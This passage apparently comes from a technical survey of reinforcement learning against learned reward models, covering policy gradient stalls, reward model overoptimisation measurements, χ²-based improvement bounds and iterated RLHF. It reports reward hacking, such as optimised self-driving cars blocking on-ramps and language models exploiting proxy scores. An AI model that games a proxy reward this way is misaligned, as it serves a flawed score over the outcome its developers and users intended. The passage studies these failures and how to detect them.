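Neural networks lack both of these advantages. Their outputs share parameters, so a step that makes a good answer more probable can also make a similar bad answer more probable. Training also estimates slopes from samples, so an unrepresentative batch can move the parameters in the wrong direction. Either error does more damage when the step is large.

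### No differences, no signal

The weight w(y) can never lower expected reward, but it can leave expected reward almost unchanged. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common policy gradient method for language models, samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all answers in a group earn the same reward, every difference is zero and the group adds nothing to the reward part of the update.

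With pass-fail rewards, all the answers in a group often get the same reward, which leaves the policy nothing to learn from. If a policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of 16 answers contains both passes and failures with probability 1 − p^16 − (1 − p)^16. A mixed group is almost certain at p = 50%, but the probability falls to 15% at p = 1% and 1.6% at p = 0.1%. It is also only 15% at p = 99%, but the policy has little left to learn from a problem it almost always solves, whereas it still has a great deal to learn from the hard ones.

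Larger groups help with sampling, but even exact slopes can be nearly flat. For very small steps, expected reward rises at a rate equal to the sum of the squared slopes:

$$\frac{dJ}{dt} = \sum_y \pi(y)^2\,(r(y)-J)^2 \;\le\; \sum_y \pi(y)\,(r(y)-J)^2 = \mathrm{Var}(r)$$

Reward variance therefore limits the speed of improvement. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, credit Razin and colleagues (2025) with showing that a reward model which induces low reward variance creates a flat landscape that slows policy gradient. Even a reward model that ranks every answer correctly could still slow training if its scores are too close together. Multiplying all rewards by ten would offset scores that are equally close on every prompt, but it would not correct the imbalance in a reward model that separates answers clearly on some prompts and barely on others.

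The squared probability in the formula also puts policy gradient at a disadvantage relative to exact reweighting. Suppose a pass-fail problem has one correct answer, with probability 1%, and one wrong answer. Exact reweighting would solve this in one round. Under policy gradient, the success rate initially rises by about 0.0002 per unit of training time, because the slope for the correct answer is proportional to its small probability.

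Kakade and Langford give two examples in which a gradient method with a correct reward makes no progress in any reasonable time. One is a row of states with a goal at the right-hand end. Two of the three available actions lead left and one leads right. With 50 states, a policy that chooses at random needs about 10^15 steps on average to reach the goal. Until it does, any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero. This estimate is numerically very accurate, since the true gradient is tiny, but it doesn't show which way to change the policy. The obstacle in this example is the practical limit set by the policy's initial support.

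Their other example has only two states. The policy initially spends 80% of its time in state i and 20% in state j, so it starts with plenty of experience of both. Learning to stay in i raises reward at first, but it also reduces visits to j, and the policy needs to learn in j to do really well. The share of time in j falls as low as 10^-7, and average reward reaches an extremely flat plateau at 1 (their plots run on a scale of ten million time units). Kakade and Langford computed these curves in the limit of infinitely small steps, so smaller steps would not help.

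Kakade and Langford's remedy is to start the agent from a wider spread of states and mix only a small fraction of each new policy into the old one. With high probability, every update then raises the expected reward averaged over those starting states, and the procedure stops after a bounded number of updates. But the developer wants to raise expected reward from the task's own starting states, and Kakade and Langford say that in general an update cannot improve both.

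### Lingering near a mediocre answer

Policy gradient can also stall when the model is able to produce good outputs, if a mediocre output is much more probable. Shang and colleagues prove this for a single prompt with a finite set of outputs, assuming exact gradients and very small steps. In their main theorem, each output in effect has its own adjustable score, so expected reward never falls.

Their controlled experiment gives the best output a reward of 1, a mediocre output 0.8 and all others −1. Suppose the mediocre output starts with a probability of 10%, the best with 1%, and the others with 89% combined. Expected reward is then −0.80. The best output has a slightly larger advantage than the mediocre one (1.80 against 1.60), but each score rises in proportion to probability times advantage, which is 0.018 for the best output and 0.16 for the mediocre one. The mediocre output's score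 therefore grows about nine times as fast, and its lead widens.

Once the poor outputs have almost disappeared, expected reward is close to 0.8 and the mediocre output no longer has a positive advantage. The best output now gains on it, but very slowly. If q is the small remaining probability of the best output, then

$$\frac{dq}{dt} \approx 0.4\,q^2$$

and the policy needs about 2.5/q units of time to escape. Halving q doubles the wait. Exact reweighting by rewards of 1 and 0.8 would raise the odds of the best output by a quarter in every round, so halving q would add only about three rounds.

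The theorem compares training on this correct reward with training on an altered one that gives the mediocre output the lowest possible score. For any length of time T, if the best output is initially rare enough, training on the correct reward takes at least T longer to get close to the best reward. This is because the probability of the best output falls while the policy moves towards the mediocre one. Moving away from the mediocre output then takes time at least proportional to p^(−14/13), where p is the best output's starting probability, whereas training on the altered reward takes time at most proportional to 1/p.

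So the delay has no upper limit, but these rates guarantee only a modest ratio between the two training times. Making the best output a thousand times rarer multiplies the guaranteed ratio by about 1.7. The actual ratio may be larger, since the proof only bounds one time from below and the other from above.

The experiment followed the predicted pattern. When Shang and colleagues trained on the correct reward, the policy first concentrated on the mediocre output and stalled there. When they changed only that output's reward, from 0.8 to −1, the policy moved directly to the best output. The difference in training time was larger when the best output was rarer at the start. Training with sampled slopes gave similar results. A wrong reward can therefore raise the true reward faster than the correct one, which makes it harder to judge a reward model by counting its errors.

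How much this matters for a language model depends on how its outputs are related. Shang and colleagues also analyse outputs that share parameters. If the features of the best and mediocre outputs point in similar directions, training on the mediocre output need not keep the policy from reaching the best one. If they point in opposing directions, the delay grows and the policy may never reach it.

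To look for the effect in a real model, they trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with GRPO to satisfy two formatting constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One version gave half credit for each constraint, and the other rewarded only responses that met both. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, it could learn only the easier one with half credit but both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the starting rates were similar, both versions tended to work. These results fit the theory, but in some runs with uneven starting rates, the model learned both constraints quickly with half credit and failed to with the all-or-nothing reward. That failure is understandable, because the all-or-nothing reward gives no signal until the model happens to meet both constraints in the same response.

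### A reported collapse on programming problems

The update can also leave a policy worse than it started, as Lin (2026) reports in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*. Lin trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, on competitive programming problems. At each step the model wrote 16 programs for a problem, and an automatic grader gave 1 to programs that passed all the tests and 0 to the rest. The update rule was REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, without subtracting an average reward. In a 200-step run, pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps, then fell to near zero by the end.

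Lin then tried several remedies, including adding a KL penalty to three consecutive runs of 50 steps. Without a penalty, the runs ended with pass@1 at 6%, 75% and 22%. With a constant penalty they ended at 7%, 10% and 8%, and with an increasing one at 0%, 6% and 0%. Lin's explanation is that the penalty tied each run to the degraded model left by the previous run.

The main comparison used ten consecutive runs of 20 steps, on the 7B model and a 3B one. The CARE method compared each run's final score with its peak, and could then return to an earlier checkpoint or shorten the next run. An early-stopping rule carried forward the highest-scoring checkpoint and let the next run continue for about three steps past the step where the previous one peaked. Lin also replaced REINFORCE with GRPO. The table gives average pass@1 at the end of the ten runs.

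| Remedy | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 11.8% |
| CARE | 9.5% | 13.8% |
| Early stopping | 8.2% | 22.2% |
| GRPO | 6.8% | 20.7% |
| GRPO with early stopping | – | 17.0% |

Each average comes from three to five repetitions, whose results vary widely. The 17.0% average includes one repetition that ended at zero. For the 7B model, every figure is below the 25.0% that Lin reports for the same model before any training, so on these numbers, not running the loop would have worked better than any of the remedies.

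Lin blames the optimiser, arguing that continued training narrows the policy around a few patterns that happened to earn reward and overwrites its broader programming ability. But Lin did not track the diversity of the programs during training, so the narrowing is an interpretation. The paper also reports no audit of the grader.

The grader's pass rate itself collapsed, so overoptimisation of a faulty grader cannot be the explanation, because that would have kept the pass rate high while the quality of the programs fell. A technical fault could still explain the collapse, such as a test environment that began to reject valid programs. Changing only the update rule raised the 7B model's final average from 11.8% to 20.7%, which suggests that the optimiser matters, although the uncertainty ranges overlap slightly.

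The collapse may also have been smaller than it appears. The score at each step is the share of 16 programs that pass on one randomly chosen problem, so it depends heavily on whether that problem is easy. (The reported 25% and 81% match 4 and 13 passes out of 16.) A model that never changed and could solve one problem in twenty every time would have a 92% chance of at least one perfect score over 50 steps, and its final score would usually be much lower. Comparing its peak with its final score would make it appear to rise and collapse. Lin finds that on average 78% of the drop from peak to end occurs in a single step and takes this as a sign of an abrupt transition, but switching from an easy problem to a hard one would look the same.

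A follow-up test strengthens the doubt. Lin restarted training for 20 steps from two checkpoints of the long run, one saved at its peak (step 50) and one after its supposed collapse (step 150). The restarts averaged 27% and 24% respectively, and the one from step 150 began at 41%, although Lin emphasises that they ended at 81% and 0%. Lin never repeated the long run.

Two of the paper's evaluations also give conflicting scores for the 7B model after five runs of plain REINFORCE. It scored 12.3% in one, half its score before training, and 41.5% in the other, higher than an untrained 32B model. The evaluations used different problems, but the 32B model scored similarly on both (37.7% and 34.2%), so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap. Scoring every saved checkpoint on one large, fixed set of problems would show whether the model lost its ability, and rerunning the failed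 programs through an independent grader would show whether they were wrong.

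## Selection by a fixed learned reward model

When a loop weights outputs by a learned score r̂ instead of the true reward r, the covariance identity still gives the change in expected true reward, provided that training reproduces the selected distribution exactly:

$$J(\pi_{t+1}) - J(\pi_t) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_t\big(r,\, w(\hat r)\big)}{E_t[w(\hat r)]}$$

Expected true reward therefore rises in a round exactly when true reward covaries positively with the weights among the current policy's outputs. Expected proxy reward cannot fall, because the weights grow with the score. The covariance between true reward and the weights depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so selection with the same reward model can raise expected true reward in one round and lower it in a later one.

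### One wrong score

In the earlier example, outputs A, B, C and D start with probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and their true rewards are 1, 2, 4 and 0. Suppose a reward model scores A, B and C correctly but gives D a score of 8, and each round weights outputs by their scores. The covariance in each row of the table determines whether true reward rises in the next round. Ranking accuracy covers pairs of outputs drawn from that round's policy, excluding pairs with equal true reward.

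| Round | Share of C | Share of D | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward | Covariance | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1.64 | 1.56 | 0.68 | 96% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 2.37 | 1.98 | 0.67 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 3.58 | 2.26 | −0.75 | 61% |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 5.00 | 2.05 | −2.87 | 29% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 6.20 | 1.47 | −3.54 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 7.00 | 0.90 | −2.80 | 3% |

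The policy improves for two rounds because most of the probability that leaves A goes to better outputs. But D's score is twice C's, so the odds of D against C double every round, and by round 2 D is common enough to make the covariance negative. Expected proxy reward rises throughout, so it doesn't reveal this change. Ranking accuracy falls if the developer keeps measuring it on fresh outputs, but it is still 61% when the covariance turns negative, because it counts correctly ordered pairs regardless of how far apart their rewards are. If the developer measured it only once, on the starting policy's outputs, the result would be 96%.

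Low error on the training data does not rule this out. Under the starting policy, the mean squared error of the scores is 0.01 × 8² = 0.64. If D instead starts with a probability of one in a million, and the rest of its original probability goes to A, the mean squared error drops to 0.000064. The policy with the highest expected score still always produces D and earns zero reward. By making D rarer, we can push the training error below any positive target without changing the fact that this policy has the lowest expected true reward.

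The rarer D takes longer to spread, so true reward now climbs to 3.96 by round 9, close to the maximum of 4, before falling to 0.32 by round 20. Making D ten thousand times rarer delays its spread by only about 13 rounds, because its odds against C still double each round. These figures assume exact updates. A loop that draws 1,000 outputs per round would have about a 0.1% chance of drawing D in its first round and might never draw it.

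Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, based their definition of reward hacking on this pattern. They call a score a proxy if it correlates positively with true reward under some base policy, and they say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. They tested the definition in five settings, including a traffic simulator where the true reward depends on commuting time and the proxy is average speed. The true reward and the proxy are correlated under ordinary driving, but the optimised self-driving cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic fast and left everyone on the ramps waiting.

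| Setting | True reward, base policy | True reward after optimising the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 |

In all five settings, the proxy correlated with true reward under the base policy, and optimising it without restraint lowered true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues took the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators from earlier research on reward hacking, so the results show that a sensible proxy can fail badly but not how often proxies do. The language-model setting used a larger reward model in place of the true reward. The researchers did not train a policy on that model for comparison because they found that it, too, could be hacked with enough optimisation.

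### Noisy human choices

The sign of a covariance also matters when people select outputs directly and some of them choose badly. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, extended the loop of Ferbach and colleagues, in which a person picks one of K outputs and the next model trains on the picks. A share φ of the choices now comes from people who follow a different reward r̃, whether through carelessness or malice. For large K, their Lemma 3.1 gives the next policy, and from it we get

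$$E_{t+1}[e^r] - E_t[e^r] = (1-\varphi)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[e^r]}{E_t[e^r]} + \varphi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_t[e^r, e^{\tilde r}]}{E_t[e^{\tilde r}]}$$

The variance term is the gain from genuine choices and is never negative. The covariance term is the effect of the odd choices and can have either sign. If it is negative and larger in size than the variance term, the average of e^r falls.

Suppose only B and C are left, with rewards 2 and 4, and 20% of choices come from people whose preferences are exactly reversed. While C is rare, its share grows. As C takes over, the variance shrinks, so the genuine choices help C less, while the reversed ones do more damage by bringing back B. C's share settles at about 89%, and would fall if it started higher. The share of reversed choices is the same throughout, so the loop changes direction only because the policy has moved.

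In Lemma 3.3, Wei and Zhang give upper and lower bounds for any K. The bounds contain the same variance and covariance, multiplied by (K − 1)/K and divided by extreme values of e^r and e^r̃ instead of averages. Wei and Zhang conclude that the loop can still converge to the highest reward if the covariance is positive, but that convergence is no longer guaranteed if it is negative.

The lower bound cannot hold as printed when the covariance is positive, because it divides the covariance by the smallest value of e^r̃. Take two equally likely outputs for which e^r is 1 and 2 and e^r̃ is 1 and 10. With K = 2 and φ = 0.9, the bound puts the next average of e^r above 2.5, although its maximum is 2. With few candidates, a positive covariance between e^r and e^r̃ does not ensure that the average of e^r rises. The covariance identity shows that, for any K, the expected reward itself rises exactly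 when r covaries positively with the weights that the mixture of choices produces.

### A guarantee for a single round

Since nobody observes the true reward of every output, developers cannot compute these covariances directly. They can, however, limit the possible loss. Write e(y) = r̂(y) − r(y) for the error in an output's score. Expected true reward is expected proxy reward minus expected error, so for a step from π to π′,

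$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \big[\hat J(\pi') - \hat J(\pi)\big] - \big[E_{\pi'}[e] - E_{\pi}[e]\big]$$

The rise in expected error is the covariance, under the old policy, between an output's error and the ratio π′(y)/π(y). A covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations, which gives

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \;\ge\; \hat J(\pi') - \hat J(\pi) - \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi', \pi)\,\mathrm{Var}_\pi(e)}$$

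$$\text{where}\quad \chi^2(\pi', \pi) = \sum_y \frac{(\pi'(y) - \pi(y))^2}{\pi(y)}$$

So the true gain is at least the proxy gain minus an allowance, which is large only if the policy changes a lot and the scores are unreliable. A developer can estimate the proxy gain and the χ² divergence from samples, and the error variance by having people rate some of the old policy's outputs. The scores must be on the same scale as the true reward, but adding a constant to all of them doesn't affect the bound, so it applies to Bradley-Terry scores, which are defined only up to an added constant.

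In round 1 of the example, the proxy gain is 0.73 and the allowance is 0.53, so the bound certifies a true gain of at least 0.20. The actual gain is 0.42. In round 2, the proxy gain of 1.21 is 0.02 short of the allowance, so the bound does not certify a gain, although true reward still rises by 0.28. In round 3, the proxy gain is 0.45 short, and true reward falls. A developer who accepted only certified rounds would therefore stop after round 1 with a true reward of 1.98, one round before the peak of 2.26.

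When a loop weights outputs by their scores, as this one does, the bound simplifies to

$$J(\pi_{t+1}) - J(\pi_t) \;\ge\; \frac{\sigma_{\hat r}}{E_t[\hat r]}\,\big(\sigma_{\hat r} - \sigma_e\big)$$

with both standard deviations taken under the current policy. It certifies a round exactly when the scores vary more than their errors do. From round 0 to round 2, the standard deviation of the scores rises from 1.09 to 2.26, but that of the errors rises from 0.80 to 2.97.

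Estimating the error variance is the weak point. A sample of fifty outputs from the starting policy has about a 61% chance of containing no D. In that case, the estimated variance is zero, and the developer would mistake the entire proxy gain for a true gain.

The allowance depends on χ² rather than KL divergence because KL can stay small when a policy moves towards outputs that were almost absent before. Raising an output's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred gives a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats but a χ² divergence of about 100. If that output's score is 100 points too high, it contributes only 0.01 to the error variance under the old policy, but the step adds one point of error to expected proxy reward. The bound allows for this error, since √(100 × 0.01) = 1.

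*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses χ² to measure how well the accuracy of a reward model trained on one policy's outputs carries over to another policy. It also shows that if rewards span a range R, the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β can multiply an output's probability by up to roughly exp(R/β). Adding a χ² term to the penalty lowers this limit to roughly 1 + R/β. For R/β = 10, the limits are about 22,000 and 11.

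Laidlaw and colleagues prove a similar bound that uses the correlation ρ between score and true reward under the old policy:

$$\frac{J(\pi') - J(\pi)}{\sigma_r} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\hat J(\pi') - \hat J(\pi)}{\sigma_{\hat r}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\pi',\pi)}\right)$$

This version does not require the score and true reward to share a scale, and it subtracts a penalty only for the part of the score that is unrelated to true reward. In the example, it guarantees gains of 0.24 and 0.15 in the first two rounds. It requires a positive correlation ρ, which is 0.70 in round 1 and 0.33 in round 2 but −0.22 in round 3, so it does not apply to round 3. For this loop, the covariance identity already shows that expected true reward rises whenever ρ is positive. The bound is more useful for other updates, whose weights need not follow the scores so closely.

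It also covers tasks with many steps, if χ² compares how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. Laidlaw and colleagues show that almost no penalty that compares only the policies' choices within each state can guarantee an improvement in general, because a small change of behaviour in one state can take the policy to quite different states.

### A comparison with learned simulators

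Researchers in robotics had met the same problem in agents that learn a model of their environment and practise inside it. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, proved that an agent's true return is at least its return in the learned model minus

$$C = \frac{2\gamma\, r_{\max}(\varepsilon_m + 2\varepsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4\,r_{\max}\,\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}$$

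Here ε_m is the model's error under the policy that collected the data, ε_π is the largest change in the policy in any state, and r_max is the largest reward in one step. As in the χ² bound, the agent's gain under the proxy must cover an allowance for error and policy movement. The χ² bound multiplies error by movement, so its allowance is zero when the reward model is perfect, however far the policy moves. C adds the two, so it stays positive even with a perfect simulator if the policy changes.

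With γ = 0.99, a perfect simulator and a policy that has moved by 1%, C is 400 r_max, but no agent can collect more than 100 r_max in total. Janner and colleagues call their analysis overly pessimistic. They derived a related bound for short practice runs that start from real situations. Taken literally, this bound is highest for an agent that never uses the simulator.

The pessimism comes from assuming nothing about how the simulator performs beyond its training data. Janner and colleagues measured this performance by training simulators on one policy's data, letting the policy keep learning, and tracking the simulators' error on the new behaviour. The error grew as the policy changed, but more slowly for simulators trained on more data. When they replaced the assumed error with the measured one, the bound did favour short practice runs. Developers of reward models can take the same measurement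 by checking scores against fresh human ratings of the current policy's outputs.

### Measurements of overoptimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the standard measurement of how a fixed reward model fails. Human ratings would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

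A language model with 1.2 billion parameters then optimised each proxy, either by best-of-n sampling or by PPO, a common policy gradient method. Best-of-n here only selects among the model's outputs and does not retrain it, so it amounts to one very strict round. PPO is closer to a loop of many small rounds with the same scorer. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

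$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where each method has its own α and β. In both formulas α sets the early gains and β the later losses. Differentiation puts the peak at d = α/2β for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The four-output loop has the same rise and fall, with its best round at about 0.8 nats.

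Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and report that the formulas predict well. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at the starting policy, so it must be wrong there.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size stayed close to chance. Using four times as much data helped considerably, whereas making four passes over the same data gave no improvement. A six-billion-parameter policy started from a better level and so gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

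Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same change in gold score, so a safe KL limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

#### Why the curves turn down

Random error in the scores is not enough to explain the fall. Suppose that the score is the true reward plus an independent error, and that both follow normal distributions. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true reward of an output with score s is then

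$$E[r \mid \hat r = s] = E[r] + \big(s - E[\hat r]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{\mathrm{Var}(r) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

If half the variance in scores is error, true reward rises by only half a point for each extra point of score, but it keeps rising without limit. Such error therefore can't explain the observed decline, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

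Independent errors can lower the winner's true reward as the number of candidates grows, if a few of the errors are very large. Suppose true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model mistakenly gives 100 extra points to one output in a thousand, regardless of quality. The winner of best-of-10 then has a true reward about 1.5 above average, and the winner of best-of-100 about 2.3. But a batch of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one overscored output, which always wins, so the gain falls to about 1.4. With 10,000 candidates, around ten are overscored, and the best of those is only about 1.5 above average.

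When errors have heavier tails than a normal distribution, this effect recurs as larger batches turn up ever larger errors. A KL limit offers little protection against such errors, because a policy can shift a small amount of probability to outputs with enormous errors while barely increasing the KL divergence.

#### Later measurements

Overoptimisation also occurs in DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula of Gao and colleagues also describes such methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence but did not remove the overoptimisation, and may have made it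 worse.

Huang and colleagues attribute DPO's weakness to the data it needs. Its guarantees require preference data that cover every policy it could produce, including bad ones, whereas a more cautious method needs data that cover only the good policy it is meant to match.

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how their curves depend on the number of comparisons, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They assume that the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy within K nats of the starting policy can then gain at most σ√(2K), which explains the square root in the earlier curves.

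The number of comparisons also limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and carry no information about any others, so the policy can do no better than to pick the best relevant response among those 2M. If a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The achievable gain therefore grows roughly with the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller, and a developer with more data should raise the KL limit only in proportion to log M.

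To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied M from 600 to 300,000. A curve in √(log M) explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward, much more than curves in M or √M did. For the smallest proxy, a curve in log M fit equally well, so the exact shape remains uncertain. Under the theoretical rule, the 500-fold increase in data would raise the ceiling by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues used the gold scores to find each peak, which a developer who does not know the true reward cannot do.

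The theory does not predict the decline itself. It assumes a reward model that gives each response the best estimate of true reward that the comparisons allow. Expected proxy reward therefore equals expected true reward for every policy, averaged over the possible true rewards. Once the data are exhausted, further optimisation neither raises nor lowers expected true reward. For true reward to fall, the reward model must score some outputs higher than its data justify, and the policy must learn to produce those outputs.

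### Which errors matter

The wrong score for D harms training because it is so high. If D scored 1.2 instead of 8, it would still wrongly rank above A, but its score would be below the policy's average, so it would lose probability from the first round and the loop would converge to C. Shang and colleagues, who found that a policy trained on a correct reward can linger near a mediocre output, use such differences to sort scoring errors by their effect on policy gradient training.

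A *harmful* error gives a poor output too high a score. If that score is above the best output's, the policy may end up producing the poor one. Even a middling score can do harm, because the policy may spend a long time near the poor output. A *beneficial* error gives a low score to a mediocre output that the policy would otherwise stay near for a long time.

*Benign* errors have little effect, either because the output's wrong score is below the policy's starting average, so the output generally gains no probability, or because the output is so improbable at the start that it hardly influences training. Shang and colleagues prove that an improbable error changes the trained policy by at most a chosen amount if its starting probability is small enough, but the permitted probability shrinks exponentially with training time. For example, the one-in-a-million version of D does no visible harm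 in nine rounds of exact reweighting but ruins the policy by the twentieth.

Ranking accuracy does not distinguish between these errors. Suppose a different reward model swaps the scores of A and B but scores C and D correctly. The model's ranking accuracy is only 34%, because A and B make up most of the starting policy's outputs. But true reward still rises in every round and tends to 4, because C has the highest score. Training with the 96%-accurate reward model, which overrates D, drives true reward to zero.

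Shang and colleagues propose a *harm-aware* accuracy, which does not penalise a wrong ranking if the worse output scores below the policy's average. It makes no difference in this comparison, since A's wrong score of 2 is just above the starting average of 1.86. The accuracies are still 34% and 96%, so the wrong reward model still comes out ahead.

They tested their measure by training four language models of one to three billion parameters, each against 13 reward models. Another reward model stood in for the true reward. For each language model, they ranked the 13 reward models by accuracy and by how much training against them raised the true reward, then compared the two rankings. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually gave a gain closer to the best available than choosing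 by ordinary accuracy. Giving more weight to probable outputs did not reliably help.

Even so, the rank correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. Shang and colleagues saw similar trends with a different set of prompts, with another stand-in for the true reward, and with a GPT model judging the trained models' responses.

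## Retraining the reward model on the policy's own outputs

Fresh labels can correct a reward model that overrates an output. In the four-output example, the overrated D makes up 16% of the policy's outputs after two rounds, so a developer who labels new outputs will almost certainly notice the error. If the developer then retrains the reward model until it scores D correctly, the next round removes D and raises expected true reward from 2.26 to 3.25. The resulting policy is the same as if the scorer had been perfect for all three rounds, because overrating D never changed the proportions of A, B and C relative to one another.

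Scores that are too low are harder to correct. Suppose the reward model scores A, B and D correctly but gives C, the best output, 0.5 instead of 4. C's share then falls from 9% to about 0.03% in five rounds, and a developer who labels 1,000 fresh outputs has only a 24% chance of finding C among them. The policy converges on B, which has a reward of 2, while the reward model correctly scores almost everything the policy produces.

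Retraining the reward model on the policy's outputs adds a second feedback path to the loop. The reward model's scores determine which outputs become common, and those outputs then determine what it learns next.

Christiano and colleagues tested their system without this second path, by training its reward predictor only on comparisons gathered at the start. Because the agent's behaviour then changed, the predictor captured only part of the true reward. Maximising that part sometimes produced bizarre behaviour. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies became extremely long. An untrained agent loses far more points than it wins, so the early clips probably contained little evidence about scoring. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback throughout training.

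### Scores before and after retraining

Expected proxy rewards from before and after the reward model is retrained aren't comparable. In the example with the overrated D, the correction lowers expected proxy reward from 3.58 to 2.26, although the policy hasn't changed. One round later it is 3.25. A developer who compared 3.58 with 3.25 would conclude that the policy had got worse, when its true reward had risen by about a point.

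Some changes in the scores carry no information, such as a shift in the arbitrary constant of Bradley-Terry scores. The spread of the scores can also change, which alters training. For example, doubling every score has the same effect on the best KL-regularised policy as halving the penalty coefficient β. *B-Pref*, a 2021 benchmark for learning from preferences, therefore warns that a reward function updated during training may be non-stationary.

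Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, rescale each reward model's scores to zero mean and unit variance before comparing the models. This removes any added constant or positive scale factor, but it also makes the policy's average score zero in every round, so the rescaled scores can't show whether the policy has improved. A developer can check for improvement by scoring the old and new policies' outputs with the same reward model, preferably one trained on labels for both. Those scores are still only a proxy, so Wolf and colleagues evaluated every round with a separate, fixed gold model.

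### Four simulated rounds

Wolf and colleagues used a Pythia language model with 410 million parameters as the policy. The reward models had 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs, and the gold model had 7 billion. In each round, the policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better one. A new reward model was trained on these choices, and the policy was then trained against it with PPO for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds of each variant with eight random seeds, except for one variant that had four seeds. They measured gold scores on 2,000 held-out instructions.

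The variants differed in three respects:

| Design choice | Options | Most reliable option |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used to train the reward model | The newest 1,000; all so far; a fixed-size sample from every round | All so far |
| Reward model used for scoring | The newest; the average or minimum of all scores so far; one model with averaged parameters | Little difference among the smaller models |
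| Policy at the start of a round | The original; the previous round's result; a point between earlier policies | The original |

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at such distances with every method of combining the comparisons, as long as each round restarted from the original policy. Pooling all comparisons gave the highest scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats.

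Fresh data and additional data both seem to have helped. The variant that used only the newest comparisons had 1,000 in every round, so a larger dataset can't explain its improvement, although this variant was run with only four seeds. The pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round, and Wolf and colleagues attribute its further advantage to the larger dataset. That is plausible, since Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons stayed close to chance. Wolf and colleagues do not report results for one round with 4,000 comparisons from the original policy, which would show how much of the final result a developer could get without retraining.

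Combining old reward models worked less well than pooling their data. Among the 70-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or the parameters did no better overall than using the newest model alone. Among the 160-million-parameter models, using either the average or the minimum score came close to the pooled result by the fourth round.

The gains shrank with each round and levelled off after about three rounds. A small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth round in every design. The average proxy and gold scores moved closer together, but the mismatch between their full distributions grew again in every round once the policy had changed enough.

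#### Restarting or continuing

The policy each round started from determined whether these gains lasted. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. When they sampled comparisons the same way but restarted each round from the original policy, every round improved on the one before.

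Wolf and colleagues blame the loss of variety in the continued policy's outputs. The outputs then differ little in reward, which leaves little to gain from selecting among them, so a better reward model may come too late to help.

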